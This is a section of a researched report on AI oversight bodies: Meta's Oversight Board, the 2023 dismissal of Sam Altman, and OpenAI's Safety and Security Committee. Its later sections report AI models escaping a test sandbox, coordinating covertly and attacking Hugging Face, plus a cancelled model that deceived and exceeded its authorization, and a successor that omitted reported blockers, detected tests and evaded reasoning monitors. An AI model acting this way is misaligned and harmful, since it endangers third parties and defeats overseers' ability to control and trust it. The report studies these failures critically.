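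A few months later, in its five-year account, the board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. Mansour later wrote that Meta had implemented 75% "in full or in part," and news reports have repeated the number. That is far more than the August table supports, unless Meta finished most of the work in progress within a few months. It would be fairer to say that Meta has demonstrably acted on a third of the recommendations and may have acted on many more.

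The board's staff made this count, using published information and internal data from Meta. They ask for proof, which makes their figures more credible than Meta's own. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), but it can mark a recommendation "complete" after carrying out only part of it. Still, the staff's figures are the board's measure of its own influence, and both the board and Meta benefit if they are high.

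The count also gives a clearer web page the same weight as a change affecting millions of people. The board has tried to measure the effects of some recommendations. Meta used to remove many posts that used "shaheed," an Arabic word often translated as "martyr," to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals. It removed more posts over this word than over any other single word. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. The rule change probably contributed, but the team only compared the months before and after, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

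Meta also began labeling AI-generated content in May 2024 after a board recommendation. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labeled items and clicked on the labels of 6 million of them, under 2%. People can notice a label without clicking on it, so the click rate doesn't measure whether labels keep people from being fooled.

The best evidence of a practical improvement comes from cross-check, a program that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta could remove them. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or months while they waited for review. The board made 32 recommendations, including one to clear the backlog. Meta then reported that decision times for 90% of reviews in the first half of 2023 had fallen by 96% from the previous six months.

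### What Meta decides without the board

The board examined cross-check only after a whistleblower revealed the program. Microsoft's reviewers also lacked information about the Israeli military's recordings, but Meta, unlike Microsoft, had the facts all along. The board depends on Meta to answer its questions, and Meta sometimes withholds data. After Meta wrongly removed several American posts about abortion, the board asked it to publish regular figures on how accurately it enforces its rules on violent speech. Meta hasn't provided them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those errors were isolated.

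The board's influence faced its biggest test in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking program in the United States and loosened hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts unless a user reported them. Zuckerberg had once justified creating the board by saying that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions" on its own, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

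Meta doesn't appear to have formally consulted the board about the changes. In April 2025 the board said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure," and hadn't said publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The board issued this criticism with a set of rulings that included 17 recommendations. Some rulings upheld Meta's decisions to leave up controversial posts, including posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, and others ordered it to remove racist slurs. The Daily Wire reported that Meta welcomed the rulings that protected speech and didn't mention the others.

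Meta had to obey those rulings, but it kept the new policy. The board had recommended that Meta study how the looser rules might harm LGBTQ people and people in poorer countries, and report on its progress every six months. Meta answered in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and its public table still listed that status a year later.

Meta did not involve the board when it replaced American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, but it later asked the board for advice on introducing the notes in other countries. The board set out conditions under which Meta should delay the introduction until it had reduced the risks, and Meta agreed to follow some of the advice.

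The board accepts some of this criticism, acknowledging in its five-year account that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" and that some of the impact it hoped for never came. It replies that no other outsider can get Meta to answer questions and respond to recommendations, and that even a rejected recommendation can make a problem public and lead to a later fix. The first part is convincing, since Meta answered every question in the Haifa case and journalists could hardly have made it investigate the page's owners in the same way. There is less evidence for the second part, because when Meta fixes something years later it is difficult to know who persuaded it.

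### Money and AI in 2026

The irrevocable trust protects money that Meta has already paid in, but it can't make Meta pay more. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signaled further cuts. The board's staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. Meta was trying to save money to pay for its AI infrastructure.

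One option was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other companies. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that the board was interested in working with AI developers, but that Meta had not agreed to let it go ahead. Engadget also reported that Meta had paid only half of its planned contribution for 2028 while the talks continued.

On May 28, Meta committed enough extra money to keep the board running through 2028 and promised to keep referring cases and answering recommendations, according to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The sum was $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, which cited Reuters. This gives the board about two more years, but its members now know that the company they criticize will decide whether to renew their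 budget. Their rulings that September suggest that this hasn't made them gentler so far.

Meanwhile, the board has taken on new subjects. In June 2026 it ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account and upheld Meta's decision. In July it published research on language models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The board called this "censorship by proxy." The finding is useful, but the board has no authority over these products, and the other four companies don't have to respond to it.

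### Could a similar board review model releases?

The board studies one post closely and uses it to improve how Meta treats many others. This suits content moderation because Meta makes an enormous number of similar decisions and can reverse most of them. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the user loses an audience for a while, but Meta can restore the post and correct the rule.

A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and each model differs from the last. The Haifa ruling took almost nine months, far longer than OpenAI's GPT-4o update lasted, and even an expedited ruling can take 30 days. A 30-day review could work if the developer handed over the model a month before launch and accepted the delay. A board reviewing models would also need people who could judge tests for dangerous capabilities, while the Oversight Board's members mostly apply human rights law to speech.

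The board usually acts after a user complains, but a model has no users before its release, so the company itself or an employee willing to object would have to bring the case. Waiting until after the release is acceptable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can keep copies whatever a board later decides.

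The method is better suited to decisions made after release. AI companies constantly decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, which accounts to close, and how the chatbot should answer someone who seems suicidal. Most of these decisions are reversible, and the people they affect can complain. A board that took up a few complaints about ChatGPT's flattery might have pushed OpenAI to test for it before the April 2025 update, since earlier versions had the same fault. But the board would still have to find the few cases that reveal a widespread problem. Bhattacharya reports in *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge* that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, has questioned whether the Oversight Board has the capacity and regional reach to do this for AI.

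A board could also review a few past releases in detail, much as investigators study plane crashes. It could question the testers, publish what the company knew at the time, and recommend changes that the company must respond to before its next launch. Because these reviews would come after the release, a developer would still need someone with the power to block a release beforehand.

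## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board of directors had the power to choose who ran the company, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which can only overrule Meta about posts. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The company's investors had no vote on the decision. Five days later, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

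### A nonprofit in charge of a business

The board governed OpenAI's original nonprofit, which still controlled the whole business in 2023. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. Most directors were independent, and none of those held equity in the business.

Investors put money into a company under the nonprofit and received a share of its profits up to a cap. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes the terms from a filing in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission. According to the filing, Microsoft could receive up to 20 times its first $1 billion and six times the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The cap on the later investment would rise by 20% a year.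 The nonprofit would get 2% of the profits until investors had received everything due to them, a total of $261 billion. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the limit on the company's profits was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic."

None of these investors could vote a director out (Fortune, 2023). But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to use all of OpenAI's technology except AGI.

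By the fall of 2023 several directors had left and six remained. Three of them ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

The six directors couldn't agree on new members. Toner later testified that they had considered four AI safety researchers, while Altman mostly proposed people with experience of commercial startups. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which was the case after the departures.

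### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday, November 16, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The board announced the dismissal on the company's website the next day, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

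The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job. He quit that day, and three other employees, including the director of research, soon followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). At first, Microsoft told O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press that it remained committed to "Mira and their team."

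Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about his return while considering alternatives. They talked with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about merging the two companies. Sutskever recalled that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. The directors also discussed having Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering" in testimony reported by Lopatto (2026).

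OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI unit there, and it offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. This made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave. On Monday, November 20, employees wrote in a letter to the directors that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI," according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. They said they might join Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman.

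The number of signatures grew throughout the day. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500, Fortune more than 700 of roughly 750 employees, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* more than 737 of 770 (about 96%). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and said he "deeply regrets" his role (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

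Investors led by Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return and a new board, Fortune (2023) reported. On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed 14 candidates for the board by text, and the Microsoft group vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he objected to two people because of their ties to competitors. He said his objections were suggestions that the board could have ignored.

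By that evening Altman was proposing a board of D'Angelo, technology executive Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, GeekWire reported. Altman would be chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky. Altman complained about the terms but wanted to accept them, and he returned on November 22.

### What the directors knew

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Its lawyers examined 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, according to Fortune (2024). According to OpenAI's summary, they also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley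 testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, though Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

Much more became public through Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

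Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior," including problems with honesty, had led to the dismissal, not any single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. McCauley confirmed six incidents that had counted against Altman. Three concerned the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft:

- Altman had assured directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
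- He had not told them about a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without its review.
- He had said, wrongly in McCauley's view, that OpenAI's legal department thought a model called GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review.

The other three were his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before it launched, his slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

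The directors also found out almost by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. Altman sat on the board as an independent director, supposedly with no financial interest in OpenAI. D'Angelo heard investors ask about the fund at a dinner and emailed colleagues to ask how it worked. According to Toner, the directors learned who owned it only from the replies.

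Much of the remaining evidence came from Murati. Sutskever used her screenshots in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

The memo relied partly on secondhand accounts, a serious weakness that OpenAI's lawyer brought out in the 2025 deposition. Sutskever had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described, and he knew of no other director who had. He had accused Altman of misrepresenting the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo, but he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

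On that point, though, Murati backed him up under oath. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal department's view, she said, "No," according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the department's head at the time, and got a different answer. Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he regretted the "misunderstandings," according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

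The testimony supports the board's brief public explanation fairly well. The directors had good reason to doubt what Altman told them, although they had not checked every accusation. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The directors' distrust of Altman was therefore more than a clash of personalities, because it was a problem for the whole structure.

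### Why the board lost

Poor preparation is the best-supported explanation. Sutskever blamed haste, his fellow directors' inexperience and legal advice that "wasn't very good." Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said nobody would tell him which incidents the words "consistently candid" referred to, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup."

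The directors may have kept quiet partly because a fuller explanation would have exposed Murati's role. She had complained about Altman's management in writing as early as September 2022, but she never told her staff that she had helped persuade the board. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner's complaint is fair, but the board had chosen Murati as interim chief executive, apparently without making sure that she would defend the decision.

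A second explanation is that OpenAI depended on staff and funding it could lose. Employees had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was considering hiring them, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Many employees no doubt also admired Altman or feared for their work. Nearly all of the staff signed the letter, so it cannot show how many would really have left.

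Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency" by relying on OpenAI's research, GeekWire reported. He also testified that he feared OpenAI employees would leave en masse, according to The American Bazaar. Hiring them would have been very expensive. Microsoft's calm statement on Friday suggests that it might have worked with a new chief executive if the staff had accepted one.

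Some directors had their own quarrels with Altman. He and Brockman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, saying that Quora's chatbot service, Poe, created a conflict of interest. In October Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. In an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss." The merger talks with Anthropic added to the suspicion.

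These conflicts probably influenced how the directors saw Altman, but they don't explain the vote very well. The board had agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify a director, and Toner said Quora wasn't doing that. Sutskever was risking about $4 billion of his own shares. And if a chief executive tries to remove directors who ask questions, those directors have to protect their seats to keep asking.

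The board may also have been wrong to dismiss Altman. Most employees evidently thought so, although they hadn't seen the evidence. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and had exceeded his expectations. But David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it reliable information. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

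Dismissing Altman was a defensible response to what the directors believed, but a warning or an investigation would have been defensible too. The directors were more clearly wrong about the consequences of dismissing him. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way."

### The power to dismiss and the power to run

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it also needed practical power, the ability to get people to do what the decision required. The directors needed an executive to lead the company, engineers to keep ChatGPT working, and Microsoft to continue supplying computers. By Monday they risked losing nearly all their employees, and they had no replacement for Microsoft.

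Toner's remark about the mission shows how far a nonprofit board's legal power might extend. A charity that exists to make AI safe shouldn't keep a dangerous company alive just because it is valuable. But if OpenAI had collapsed, many of its engineers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had rights to the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, so OpenAI's board would have given up its influence over the work without slowing it for long.

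Sutskever changed sides for a similar reason. He testified that he had expected the company to collapse if he didn't, according to CTech. He still stood by his criticism of Altman.

The directors' legal power helped them negotiate. Altman needed their agreement to return, and he accepted a board that kept D'Angelo, included a director whom Microsoft's president distrusted, and was chaired by neither him nor Brockman. But he rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months later. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Nadella said he hadn't suggested candidates with a safety background because he didn't think safety was the problem.

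### What might have changed the result

Murati's public support would probably have helped the board most. She led research, product and safety, and she could have told employees on Friday what she had told the directors. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related," so she may never have thought that Altman had to go. The directors needed to find out whether she did before they made her interim CEO. If she had refused to support them, they would at least have known that they had no credible successor.

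They could also have hired outside lawyers to investigate before they voted. The lawyers could have questioned Kwon and the others named in Sutskever's memo, then given the board findings to show Nadella and the staff. Those findings would have been much harder to dismiss as jealousy than a single sentence about candor. But Altman might have heard about the investigation and organized against the directors, as Sutskever feared. Putting him on leave while the lawyers worked might have reduced that risk, although employees could have revolted over that as well.

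A larger board might have had more experience and better relations with investors. It might also never have dismissed Altman, since Sutskever acted only after departures had changed the board's majority. Filling the empty seats would therefore have made a botched dismissal less likely, but it might not have strengthened oversight.

Different contracts could have given the board more practical power. For example, OpenAI might have made Microsoft's rights to its technology conditional on Microsoft not hiring large numbers of OpenAI's staff after a change of leadership. But Microsoft would have wanted something in return, and OpenAI's chief executive would have been negotiating a clause meant to make him easier to replace.

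Better information would have helped the directors earlier, before dismissal seemed necessary. If the safety board had reported directly to them, they could have checked Altman's statements about GPT-4 when he made them and demanded corrections one at a time. Instead they pieced together a pattern from screenshots and a dinner conversation, and by then they trusted Altman so little that they didn't dare ask him about it. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors responsibility for safety, which should make some of those checks easier.

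## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 partly because they couldn't rely on what he told them about safety reviews. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors, now checks those reviews and can hold back a model until the company fixes the model's problems. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice.

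### From Altman's committee to an independent one

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products," according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

Altman led the new committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and several senior employees also sat on it. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore help judge his own company's safety work and then, as a director, receive the committee's recommendations. One financial analyst told Carrier Management (2024) that the committee should "help streamline product development," which is not a safety goal.

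The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and its recommendations included changes to the committee itself. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command.

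OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee's new powers. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It would receive regular reports on current and future models, including what happened after their release, and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

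Altman's departure from the committee was a clear improvement. But the words "along with the full board" left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if Altman and the other directors disagreed.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI originally wanted a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The two attorneys general conditionally allowed the restructuring in October 2025.

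The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group, the new public benefit corporation, depends on a special class of shares called Class N stock. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, which wouldn't be enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.

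The agreements also set out what the committee can do:

- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors receive.
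- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The power to halt a model that is within the thresholds is probably the most useful of these, because the committee could use it to stop a flattering or dishonest chatbot as well as a dangerous one.

The approval right is less secure because it depends on a contract. But the Foundation can replace the company's directors, which an outside ethics board could not do. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a dispute over the agreement would go to a San Francisco court.

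The rule about the mission would still allow a director to vote for a risky release without mentioning money, if they sincerely believed the new model would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research or keeping OpenAI ahead of a careless rival. The Foundation also has a financial interest, since it funds its charitable work with a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was surely an attempt to do that, but its quick reversal supports his point.

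### How a model reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to release. Together with the committee's powers, it produces this sequence:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
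2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges how dangerous the model is and recommends safeguards.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations.
4. The committee oversees the leadership's decisions. It can ask for more information, require further safeguards or stop the release.

If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

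The committee is more independent of management than the Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for the company and can be overruled by its leadership. But the group is closer to the tests, which the committee's part-time directors don't run. For the arrangement to work, the committee has to hear when the leadership rejects the group's advice, preferably from the group.

Much of what the committee hears comes from the leaders who want to launch the model, but it also gets information from its meetings with the safety teams. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings is a weaker safeguard because he, like the other directors, won't see anything executives leave out of the board's papers. The earlier directors had the same problem when OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling them.

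The committee evidently sees some material before its final review, because Kolter has testified about requests for data before that point. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a minimum time for the review. If the committee received 200 pages of test results two days before a launch, it could still use its veto, but it would have trouble judging whether it should.

Smaller changes might never reach the committee, since OpenAI promised briefings only on "major" releases. When the GPT-4o update came out in April 2025, the committee could already delay launches, but OpenAI expected the change to be subtle. Kolter has since said that the committee's concerns include chatbots' effects on mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). That is a sensibly broad view of safety, but someone still has to notice that a small update might be dangerous and tell the committee.

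### Two delays and a hacking incident

In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said the committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

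This is the most direct evidence in this report so far that an oversight body changed a model's release date. It comes from the committee's own chair, but he gave it in court and had earlier passed up a chance to boast about it. The public record still doesn't include the names of the two models, the length of the delays or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Each delay could have been, for example, a three-day wait for one more test or three months of retraining. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked for anything expensive.

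Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so it is not a neutral source. But in its review of the 2025 agreements, the campaign credits OpenAI with complying on the power to halt releases. It is much more worried about events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, before the models involved were released.

During tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them. About 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

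There had been warnings. The agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

Each of these decisions concerned safety during development, which is part of the committee's remit. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. That oversight is useful, but the power to halt a release couldn't have prevented an attack by models OpenAI hadn't released. The committee would have needed a report in May or June and the authority to stop a test.

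In August OpenAI slowed work on another model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The *Preparedness Framework* required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the framework didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, so OpenAI had to determine them while much of the work was paused. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

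The committee may have helped choose the new safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve the company's framework for judging launches. But the public reason for the slowdown was a written rule, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following month.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the launch, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision.

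Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back, Ray reported. It had also become more persistent, which is useful in an agent until it meets a restriction. An agent that can't open a file might ask for permission, or it might try to bypass the restriction. OpenAI had to weigh the first model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

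Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Jain spoke for the company, but there doesn't appear to be any public account of who made the final decision or whether the committee took part. Kolter's two formal requests can't include one for this delay, because he testified more than four months earlier.

OpenAI's leaders could stop the launch without the committee, because the company's procedures let them hold back a model themselves. The committee may have heard about the decision only afterward. Kolter and his colleagues may also have asked hard questions about the test results, or the leaders may have expected them to.

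The decision therefore isn't evidence that the committee can stop a launch. To judge what part the committee played, outsiders would need to know when it first saw the results and what the leaders were planning then.

The decision was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and already had a new flagship to sell. Releasing a model that overstepped its instructions would have been embarrassing as well as risky, because the Hugging Face attack had made the company's control over its agents a public issue and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

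OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In its launch announcement, the company wrote that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool, Codex, that substantially reduced these omissions.

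GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorization and reporting its actions. GPT-6.2 was roughly level overall, with some faults in reporting, and OpenAI seems to have accepted a mixed result the second time. That may have been reasonable, but it was a judgment call, and the committee's view of it doesn't appear to be public either.

The model's system card, OpenAI's report on its abilities and risks, also described more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better than earlier models at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good scores from such a model are harder to interpret because the model may behave differently when it does not detect any checks. Directors who see only a summary of the scores could easily miss this problem.

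### Who sits on the committee now

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who is well qualified to notice such problems, to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

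The announcement named only one of his fellow members, Kolter. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of the Foundation that month, so they probably still serve on the committee, which would give it five members. D'Angelo is the only remaining director of the four who dismissed Altman, but his company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, which gives him a business reason to stay on good terms with Altman.

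Kolter and Christiano can follow the company board's discussions as non-voting observers, but they exercise their power through the Foundation. Before Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who wasn't also a director of the company. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second such director, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. The Foundation's other directors still sit on the board of the company they supervise.

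Christiano has another possible conflict because he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, including OpenAI's. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations prevents him from helping to test a competitor's model while overseeing OpenAI's, but the government loses an expert's help with some of its most important work. It is less clear how the recusal applies to general standards, which would affect OpenAI along with other developers.

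The committee needs staff as well as expertise. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. A year later the Not For Private Gain review, which Calvin wrote with other lawyers, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation's known hires worked on grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

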